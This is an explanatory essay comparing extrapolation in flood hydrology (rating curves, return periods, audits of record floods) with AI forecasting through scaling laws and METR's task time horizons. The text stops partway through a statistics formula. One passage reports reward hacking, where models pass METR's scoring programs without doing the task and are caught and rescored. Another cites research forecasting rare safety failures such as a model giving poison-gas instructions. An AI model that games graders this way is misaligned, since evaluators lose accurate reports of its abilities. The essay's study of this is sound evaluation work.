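# Extrapolating AI Scaling Trends Beyond the Observed Range: Lessons from Flood Hydrology

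## River floods, AI trends and the problem of extrapolation

Extrapolation means using a relation that holds within a set of data to estimate values outside the range of that data. Flood hydrology, the study of how much water rivers carry in flood and how often, depends on extrapolation because the floods that wreck bridges and dams are larger than almost any flow that has been measured directly. Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting depends on it too. Developers estimate how a very large model will perform from the performance of small ones, and forecasters project future progress from past progress.

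### How a river gauge works

A river gauge records the stage, which is the height of the water surface above a fixed mark. In a common design, underwater pipes let river water into a well in the bank, where the water stands level with the river and a float or sensor measures its height. The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates over 8,200 continuously recording gauges, which usually store a reading every 15 minutes, according to its *How Streamflow is Measured*.

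Most people who use the record want discharge, the volume of water passing the gauge per second, rather than stage. No instrument measures discharge directly. A crew has to go to the river, divide its cross-section into vertical strips, multiply the width, depth and water speed measured in each, and add up the results. (A newer method sends an acoustic instrument across the river to measure the water's speed from sound echoing off particles in it.) USGS crews do this at most gauges every six to eight weeks. The World Meteorological Organization's *Manual on Stream Gauging* (2010) recommends at least ten measurements a year. So a gauge's record typically gains some 35,000 stage readings a year and perhaps ten discharge measurements.

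To make a rating curve, hydrologists plot each measured discharge against the stage at that moment and fit a curve through the points. They then use the curve to convert every recorded stage into a discharge. Each gauge needs its own curve because the relation depends on the control, which is the rock ledge, stretch of channel or flood plain that governs how high the water stands for a given flow. The relation is also far from proportional. USGS gives the example of a stream whose discharge doubles as the stage rises from 5 to 10 feet but quadruples between 15 and 20 feet. Once water leaves the banks and spreads over flat land, an extra inch of stage can mean a huge increase in discharge. A break is a point like this, where the slope or form of the relation changes.

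Crews mostly measure the river at ordinary flows, because floods are rare, short and dangerous to work in. The fitted range, meaning the span of inputs that the data cover, therefore tends to stop well below the floods people care about, and the hydrologist extends the curve upward. WMO warns that such extensions "are always subject to error".

Di Baldassarre and Montanari (2009), in *Uncertainty in river discharge observations*, estimated that error for the Po in northern Italy. They used a computer model of a 330-kilometre reach of the river to generate pairs of stage and discharge for flows of 1,000 to 6,000 cubic metres per second, the ordinary range. They fitted rating curves to those points and compared the curves with the model's own values up to 12,000 cubic metres per second, a flow the river reaches about once in a century. With the better of two curve shapes, the average error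 (at the 95% confidence level) was 1.2% inside the fitted range and 11.5% beyond it. The simulated points had none of the measurement noise found at real gauges, so the tenfold increase comes entirely from the curve having the wrong shape at higher flows.

### What a 100-year flood is

A rating curve gives the size of a flood, but engineers and insurers also need to know how often a flood of that size will come. Hydrologists express this as a return period, which is the inverse of the probability that a flood at least that large will occur in any one year. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance each year, and a 1,000-year flood has a 0.1% chance. In the 1960s, the US government made the 1% flood the basis of its National Flood Insurance Program, according to USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

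The name misleads people into expecting one such flood per century, on a sort of schedule. Take a house at the edge of the area that a 100-year flood would cover, and a 30-year mortgage on it. The chance of getting through one year without that flood is 0.99. If each year is independent of the last and the probability stays put, the chance of getting through 30 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one such flood is the remainder:

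$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

The chance of at least one "100-year flood" in 30 years is 26%, which is more than most home buyers would guess from the name. Over a century the chance is 63%, so it isn't unusual for a century to pass without one. These figures assume that the annual probability stays constant. This assumption, called stationarity, often fails.

Real flood records are as irregular as the arithmetic implies. USGS used 98 years of data from the Embarras River in Illinois to estimate the 10-year flood at about 31,100 cubic feet per second. Floods above that size came 4 to 28 years apart, with an average gap of about 10 years.

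To estimate a return period, hydrologists take the highest discharge of each year at a gauge, fit a probability distribution to those peaks, and use its tail, which covers the most extreme values. The estimate can be imprecise. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% range for the 100-year flood is 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. The rating curve is also least reliable for the yearly peaks, so an error in extending the curve carries over into the estimate of how rare a flood is.

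### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a fragment of text), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The loss is the average error of those predictions on text the model was not trained on. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The network runs on every token, so compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) count six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

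A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its compute, parameters or data. In the usual form, the loss falls towards a floor, written E, that remains at any scale, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the standard method, in which a developer trains a set of small pilot models, fits the formula to their losses, and calculates the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. The paper also shows that the forecast becomes more uncertain with distance from the pilot runs, even if the formula is right.

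Researchers fit trends to small models because large ones are too expensive to train several just to compare designs. The most advanced models each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to 2025 figures in *Data on AI Models* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The fit to the small models matters only because it helps predict how larger ones will perform. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies extrapolation, not interpolation, as the practical use of a fitted law, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the purpose as predicting loss several orders of magnitude beyond the data.

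*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a successful extrapolation for models trained on records of particle collisions instead of text. The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 operations, then trained five larger models, the largest with 3.4 × 10^20. The extrapolation factor, which is the input at which a prediction is made divided by the largest input in the fitted range, reached 113. The worst of the five predictions was off by 0.66%. This was a held-out test, meaning that the predictions were checked against data kept out of the fit. It covered a single family of models on a single body of data, which is about the most favourable setting a scaling law can have.

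Extrapolating by a factor of 113 would be outlandish for a rating curve, since no river rises to a hundred times its highest measured stage. This doesn't show that scaling laws are more reliable, because a 1% error in loss is not comparable to a 1% error in discharge. Part of the loss is a floor that hardly changes with scale, and a good fit to that floor alone makes the percentage error look small.

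### Benchmarks and trends through time

Loss measures what a model can do only indirectly, so researchers also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and plot the results against the date. One widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculates the time horizon. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, giving the probability of success for tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%.

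Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the doubling time summarizes the trend. METR (2026) estimated it at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days for the period since 2023. If growth continued for two more years, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by about 13 and the faster one by about 48.

Inputs to AI also show trends. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

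Once the best models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, its scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. METR had the same problem in January 2026, when it had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

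### Three kinds of extrapolation

People use "extrapolation" for three tasks that have little in common, so evidence that one of them works is weak evidence that the others do.

The first is extending a cause-and-effect curve, such as a rating curve or a scaling law, to larger inputs. A mechanism links the two quantities (the hydraulics of the channel, or whatever it is in training that makes bigger networks predict better), and the extrapolation depends on whether their relationship keeps the same form beyond the observed range. Hydrologists use a rating curve to work back from an effect (the stage) to its cause (the flow), whereas AI developers use a scaling law to predict the loss from a compute budget they choose.

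Estimating events rarer than any on record is a different problem, because no input gets larger. More years or more tries only give an unlikely event more chances to happen. The AI counterpart of the 1,000-year flood is a rare failure, such as when a model that nearly always refuses to give instructions for making a poison gas gives them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Its formula for the chance of at least one failure is the mortgage calculation with queries in place of years and a separate probability for each query. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a billion queries would produce about a thousand.

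Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures by measuring how close each test query comes to causing one, then extrapolating from the queries that come closest. When they used samples of 900 queries to forecast misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for a safety decision, but much less accurate than the particle-physics forecasts.

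Another kind of extrapolation projects a trend through time. The date stands in for the actual causes, which are spending, chips, new training methods and the number of people working on the problem. The trend lasts as long as their combined pace does. Hydrologists face this task when they ask whether last century's 100-year flood is still the 100-year flood after a city has paved over part of the river basin or the climate has shifted.

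Many forecasts chain these tasks. To predict a frontier model's loss two years from now, a forecaster might first project compute forward, which gives a 25-fold increase at the current rate of fivefold per year, and then use a scaling law to estimate the loss at that level of compute. Predicting how often the model will do something dangerous also requires estimating a tail. An error at any stage carries into the next.

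Engineers and AI developers cannot wait for better data before extrapolating. Engineers must size a dam's spillway before the flood that will test it, and developers must commit a budget before the training run. The largest floods and training runs matter most, but they also have the fewest observations behind them. Even the 98-year record on the Embarras River, which is long, would be expected to contain only about one 100-year flood. In 2025, Epoch AI counted just over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4, the 2023 OpenAI model that was the first to take more than 10^25 operations to train. Each new record-size run is by definition outside the range of earlier runs.

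### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison between river gauging and AI scaling is an analogy drawn from two separate literatures, and it is not evidence in itself. The closest link between them is the work of Jones and colleagues, who use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that flood hydrologists also use. Hydrologists do train neural networks to predict river flow, and Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, study where those networks stop working, but applying AI to rivers is a separate subject. We therefore have to check each step of the analogy to see whether a lesson carries over.

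There are good reasons to expect that some will not. Hydrologists understood the physics of water in a channel before they fitted rating curves, whereas the explanations for scaling laws came after the curves and are still disputed. But AI developers are better placed to check their forecasts, because they can measure a large run's loss when it finishes, while a flood's peak discharge may go unmeasured unless someone reconstructs it afterwards by indirect methods.

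AI developers can also respond to a forecast by changing the system it describes. If a scaling law predicts a disappointing result, a developer can change the architecture or the training data, and the old curve then no longer describes the model being built. River channels shift too, which is why USGS crews keep remeasuring them, but those shifts are not responses to a forecast.

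## Checking what was measured and where the measurement fails

The highest points on a graph usually influence an extrapolation the most, but often nobody measured them directly. It is worth checking where each point came from before fitting a curve, because some are calculated from indirect evidence using assumptions that may fail in the extreme cases that matter most.

### The largest floods on record in the United States

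Hydrologists plot the largest known floods against the area of land that drains to each site, then draw a line over the top of them. This line, the envelope curve, is a rough guide to how big a flood can get. Thirty peak discharges from 28 floods between 1927 and 1978 determine the curve for the United States. Costa and Jarrett (2008), in *An Evaluation of Selected Extraordinary Floods in the United States*, audited all 30 for USGS.

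Crews measured only two of the 30 peaks with a current meter, which is lowered into a river to measure its speed. Just seven of the peaks occurred at a gauge that was operating at the time. For 21 of them, hydrologists used the slope-area method, which can be applied after the water has gone. A crew surveys the lines of mud and debris left at high water, works out the cross-section that the river filled and the slope of its surface, and calculates the discharge. The crew also has to judge the value of a roughness coefficient, Manning's n, which accounts for the drag of the bed and banks. The calculated discharge is inversely proportional to n, so a value that is 20% too low gives a discharge that is 25% too high.

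Costa and Jarrett recommended changes for 20 of the 30 peaks. Many of these changes left the discharge unchanged and lowered its quality grade, or relabelled it as an estimate. Five discharges changed by more than about 10%, three down and two up. Some of the causes were simple mistakes, such as arithmetic slips in hand calculations, typing errors and wrong drainage areas. In at least one case, hydrologists had drawn a rating curve without using high flows that crews had measured. None of the indirect measurements received a grade better than "fair".

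Two of the reported floods were debris flows, which are slurries of mud, boulders and water. The slope-area method assumes flowing water, so it gives no valid discharge for a debris flow, however carefully the crew surveys the channel. At Day Creek in California, lobes of coarse boulders and the remains of natural levees left by the debris flow were still visible in 2002. Costa and Jarrett therefore listed the peaks at Day Creek and at Big Creek in North Carolina as indeterminate. The same kind of fieldwork ruled out a debris flow in Eldorado Canyon, Nevada, where the sediment lay in the distinct layers that running water leaves behind.

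The error rate of a whole dataset is a poor guide to the reliability of its largest values. From a review of 50,000 peaks in California, Costa and Jarrett expected no more than about 0.1% of all floods to need revision. In their own audit of 30 extreme peaks, seven figures were either revised by more than about 10% or withdrawn, a rate more than 200 times as high. Much of the gap arises because violent floods in remote canyons are hard to measure. Selection may add to it, because the highest values in any large set of noisy measurements tend to include ones that came out too high. The audit is only weak evidence for that, since two of the five revisions were upward.

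### A gauge lost during the flood

An instrument can fail during the extreme event it is most needed to measure. On 23–24 May 2015, the Blanco River at Wimberley, Texas, rose about 35 feet in three hours. The water swamped the gauge at a stage of 40 feet, and the record stopped. USGS (2016) puts the true peak at 44.90 feet, based on high-water marks that surveyors found afterwards. The flood destroyed two gauges on the Blanco, although USGS had installed their shelters well above earlier flood peaks. The choice of a safe height was itself a failed extrapolation from past floods.

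Across Texas, 634 gauges of various kinds delivered about 98% of their possible readings that May and June. That figure doesn't reflect how important the missing readings were, and at Wimberley they included the peak. Flood damage was one of the most common reasons for missing readings, so the network was more likely to lose data when the values were extreme.

Statisticians call a reading like the last one at Wimberley censored, meaning it gives only a bound on the true value. Without the high-water marks, an analyst would have known only that the river reached at least 40 feet. Dropping the flood from the record, or entering 40 feet as its peak, would have understated the river's flood risk.

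### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

The time horizon also depends on a chain of inferences. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it using 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 in January 2026. The expanded suite has 66 very short software tasks, 157 software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, and five machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

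METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The geometric mean of four times is the fourth root of their product, so one very slow attempt affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR had no usable set of human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. The professionals also start each task without prior context, so METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

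The AI model then attempts each task several times, and the scoring program records a pass or a failure. The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results is a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. Researchers observe the passes, the failures and most of the human times, and infer the horizon from them, much as hydrologists infer a discharge from a stage and a rating curve.

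A model can consistently pass some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon then estimated at about two and a quarter hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly makes a task hard for a model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape with no mechanism behind it, and the horizon as a summary specific to one benchmark and one set of human times.

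Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. This is the closest AI parallel to the debris flows, because the run is recorded as a pass but isn't a solution. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers then rescore them. Passes without reward hacking may still overstate a model's ability, because performance drops substantially when METR grades the work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

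Few other benchmarks could serve as a cross-check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) looked at about fifteen well-known tests of AI agents and found only one, GAIA, with clear human completion times for each level of difficulty. The original paper on SWE-bench, which is among the most widely used, gives no human times.

### Where the tasks run out

The suite is weakest for the longest tasks, just as the flood record is weakest for the largest floods. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Five tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites the news site The Decoder. None takes more than 30 hours.

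The best models reached this thin region early in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then had an estimated horizon of "at least 16 hours". In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

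| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes | 4.7 | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 4.1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6.5 | Metavert |

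The upper ends of the last two intervals lie beyond the longest task in the suite. No model attempted a 55-hour task, so those upper ends are extrapolated from the shape of the curve. The Mythos estimate is best read as a censored observation, like the 40 feet at Wimberley.

The longest tasks do little to distinguish models, even when one has twice the horizon of the other. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a shallow slope of β ≈ 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass 50% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon should pass 60% of them. On five such tasks, the expected number of passes is 2.5 for the first model and 3 for the second, a difference of only half a task. Results on shorter tasks help to separate the two models only if the curve has the right shape.

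In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much its results depended on such choices. It had just fixed a mistake in the fitting procedure that had made every curve too shallow, and the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The logistic curve still predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A steep curve fits these failures very badly, so the fitted curve becomes shallower. With no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain it, its 50% point then moves towards longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better.

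Fitting other reasonable curves changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. Excluding the public tasks lowered it by 40%, to just over seven hours, almost entirely because the model had done well on the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR took the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are also noisy. About 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated on average, for the same reason that the sizes of record floods may be. METR's rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

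METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this, one that often changes an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. For example, the January expansion of the suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

Some corrections raise the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR's averages ignore. If several engineers give up on a task and one finishes quickly, counting only the successful time makes the task look too short. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also estimates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

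Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. This no longer holds if the error grows with task length. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger engineers, for instance, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

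### Whether equal multiples of time are equal gains

A chart of time horizons uses a logarithmic scale, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's curve has this assumption built in, because it makes difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, which can take any shape as long as it never falls:

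$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and α is the model's ability. All 26 models share the same β and f, so f converts human time into difficulty for AI. To check the fit, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicted the results on them. Their versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

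The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in this range tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for the models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small gain in ability, whereas the next tenfold increase required a much larger gain. Similarly, each additional foot of river stage can represent a different increase in discharge.

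This weakens METR's chart less than one might expect. The estimates that changed most belong to models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible versions give nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). So the chart seems to track some real quantity quite well, but the claim that this quantity is measured in hours is doubtful.

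The flat stretch matters more for extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that tasks longer than those in the suite follow the same straight line. Another flat stretch beyond 30 hours could make horizons rise sharply with little improvement in the models, while a steep stretch would make horizons stall even as the models kept improving.

### How a ceiling distorts a trend

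When the best models approach a benchmark's maximum score, percentage scores can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If each new model makes half as many errors as the one before, scores might rise from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 97.5%, with gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points. A curve fitted to these scores would level off, even though the error rate is still halving with each model. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%, and it could score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers.

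The ceiling hid progress differently on METR's chart, where the intervals widened and then the points stopped. Nguyen and Fithian describe the original chart as ending with Mythos in May 2026. For the next six months, developers kept releasing models, but the chart had a gap like the one in the Blanco River record. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had already suggested in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), that the chart might soon be obsolete.

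METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026. The full title of the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that growth remains exponential. The gap before the replacement was therefore not a plateau in capabilities.

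The old and new figures aren't fully comparable, though, because they come from different tasks. We know from the January expansion that changing the tasks alone can shift a model's horizon by half. The human times for the longest tasks are also still estimates.

Results on the open-ended tasks were very different. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A trend fitted to automatically scored tasks is therefore weak evidence about work that depends on judgement, just as a method designed for flowing water is wrong for a debris flow.

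### Building harder tasks in advance

Hydrologists must wait for a bigger flood to test their gauges, so they need to be ready when one comes. During the Texas floods of May and June 2015, crews made 739 discharge measurements at 420 gauges. At one site, three of these measurements extended the rating curve from 50,000 to about 90,000 cubic feet per second. USGS notes that the chance to take such measurements is usually brief, because most Texas floods last only a day or two.

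AI evaluators have an advantage here, since they can write harder tasks before any model can do them. The main obstacle is the amount of skilled work required. Four human attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so a hundred such tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight working years. Some attempts will fail, and if too many do, the evaluator has to go back to using an expert's guess. Replacing a suite also takes time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already called the suite "nearly saturated", and the replacement came out in late November.

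A new ceiling doesn't last long either. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. Starting from 40 hours, or one working week, a suite would need tasks of about 2,560 hours to still measure the best models after two years. That is more than a year of full-time work for one person. It is hard to see how anyone could measure human times on such tasks before the models had improved beyond them.

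Evaluators can fill some gaps by running a new test on an old AI model years later, whereas hydrologists studying a past flood have only the marks it left on the banks. Evaluators can do this only if someone still has the model running, which is often not the case. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

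## Fitting the curve and stating its uncertainty

Hydrologists and AI developers usually fit the same kind of formula, a power law with an offset. The offset is often the hardest constant to estimate, and it strongly affects the extrapolation.

### The two formulas

In WMO's manual, a rating curve for a river with a single control has the form

$$Q = C(h-e)^{\beta}$$

where Q is the discharge and h is the stage. The offset e is the stage of zero flow, the level at which water would stop running over the control, so h − e is the depth of water on the control. C is the discharge when that depth is one metre, and β sets how steeply discharge rises with depth. For a weir, which is a low dam that the stream flows over, β is about 1.5 if the opening is rectangular and 2.5 if it is V-shaped.

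The most widely used scaling law comes from the 2022 paper in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a language model called Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the equation's five constants to the results of training runs. One of these constants, E, is the offset and sets the floor on the loss. The β here is unrelated to the one in the rating curve.

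*On the origin of neural scaling laws* refits this formula to the Chinchilla data and gets E = 1.817, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53, of which the floor, E, makes up 72%. Making both the model and the dataset 100 times larger takes 10,000 times the compute and shrinks the other two terms to about 0.07 each, so the floor makes up 93% of the loss. If developers always split compute optimally between N and D, the two shrinking terms combine into one, and the loss is E plus a constant times a negative power of compute.

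A rearranged rating curve looks much like the scaling law:

$$h = e + \left(\frac{Q}{C}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Each formula is now an offset plus a power of the input. The power term in the rating curve grows with the flow, so e matters most when the river is low, but the one in the scaling law shrinks with scale, so E matters most for models larger than any trained so far.

This makes the floor much harder to check. At a control with a regular shape, e is the height of the lowest point, which a surveyor can measure, but nobody can measure E directly. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains that Hoffmann and colleagues identified E with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out that natural language has no known true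 model from which to calculate this entropy, so the paper estimates it from the fitted floors themselves. Its estimate for web text, from small networks, is 3.18, far above the 1.82 for the Chinchilla data. A fitted floor is therefore specific to a combination of model family, text and way of splitting text into tokens.

### How a wrong offset bends the line

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend. A rating curve is straight on these axes only if the hydrologist first subtracts the right e from every stage. WMO's manual plots a single rating with four values of e. The true value, 1.5 metres, gives a straight line, while 0 and 1 metre bend it upward and 2 metres bends it downward. Where the control is irregular and e can't be surveyed, hydrologists try different values until the line is straight.

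Suppose that e is 1.5 metres, β is 2, and the measurements cover stages from 2.5 to 4 metres. Over that range the discharge rises 6.25-fold. A hydrologist who forgets to subtract the offset e would use a stage that rises only 1.6-fold, and a straight line through the two end points would have a slope of 3.9 instead of 2. At a stage of 8 metres, the extended line gives 2.2 times the true discharge. A few measurements in the middle of the range would probably expose the mistake, because the line is about 9% too low there.

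Leaving out the floor of a scaling law similarly distorts the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits six models from Pythia, a series of openly published language models all trained on the same amount of text. Without the floor, the exponent is little more than half its value with the floor, and the mean squared error is almost ten times as large. The loss should therefore follow a curve on logarithmic axes, though many papers draw a straight line through it. A straight line is a fair approximation only while the loss is far above the floor.

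Subtracting E before plotting would straighten the curve, as subtracting e does for a river. But this requires a very accurate value of E, particularly for the largest models, whose loss is only slightly above E. Such a value usually comes from fitting the whole curve first.

### Curves that agree on the data and nowhere else

How much can the floor vary without spoiling the fit? Take a developer whose largest run used 100 times the compute of the smallest, and measure compute, C, in multiples of the smallest run. Here are two possible curves:

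$$L = 1.5 + 1.5\,C^{-0.15} \qquad\qquad L = 1.8 + 1.2\,C^{-0.212}$$

Both curves give a loss of 3.00 at C = 1 and 2.25 at C = 100. At C = 10, they differ by 1%. If the measured losses scatter by a percent or two, a developer cannot tell the curves apart from a handful of runs. The table also includes a curve with no floor, which is the straight line a developer would draw through the same two end points on logarithmic axes.

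| Floor | Exponent | Loss at C = 10 | Loss at C = 100 | Loss at C = 10,000 | C needed for a loss of 1.85 | C needed for a loss of 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.062 | 2.60 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 2,300 | 5,700 |
| 1.5 | 0.150 | 2.56 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16,000 | 154,000 |
| 1.8 | 0.212 | 2.54 | 2.25 | 1.97 | 3.2 million | never reached |

If the floor is 1.5, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes 16,000 times the compute of the smallest run. If the floor is 1.8, it takes 3.2 million times the compute of that run, about 200 times as much as with the lower floor. For a smallest run of 10^18 operations, these come to 1.6 × 10^22 and 3.2 × 10^24 operations. A loss of 1.75 would take more than 1.6 × 10^22 operations with a floor of 1.5, and no amount of compute would reach it with a floor of 1.8.

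The forecasts of the loss itself are much closer. At C = 10,000, which is 100 times the largest run, the curves with floors of 1.5 and 1.8 differ by only 5%. Both are so flat there that a small difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. The same fit can therefore be good enough for predicting the loss at a given compute budget but useless for predicting the budget needed to reach a given loss. The successful particle-physics forecasts predicted loss from a given budget, which is the easier task.

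Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real training runs. They fitted scaling laws to several independent samples, each based on 128 runs of models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimated floor varied widely between samples.

Assumptions about the floor can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard type of network for language models. One normalizes (rescales) the numbers passing through the network before each step of processing, and the other does so afterwards. When they fitted each version with its own floor, the curve for normalizing afterwards overtook the other at sizes beyond any they had trained. With a shared floor, it never did. They preferred normalizing first, partly because it was ahead near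 the data, where they trusted the curves most, and partly because the other version was harder to train well.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, remove the floor from the fit. They pair runs in which one has at least as much of both inputs as the other and a lower loss, and subtract one loss from the other. The floor, E, is the same in both, so it cancels. They fit the remaining constants to these differences and then calculate the floor. On two datasets this reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation errors, which suggests that a badly estimated floor had caused many of them. Some of the improvement may instead come from the extra weight that pairing gives to the smallest and largest runs. A developer still needs the floor to estimate the cost of reaching a particular loss.

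### The textbook error band

Statistics courses teach a formula for the uncertainty of a fitted straight line. If the points scatter around the line by a typical amount s, the standard error of the line's height at x is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

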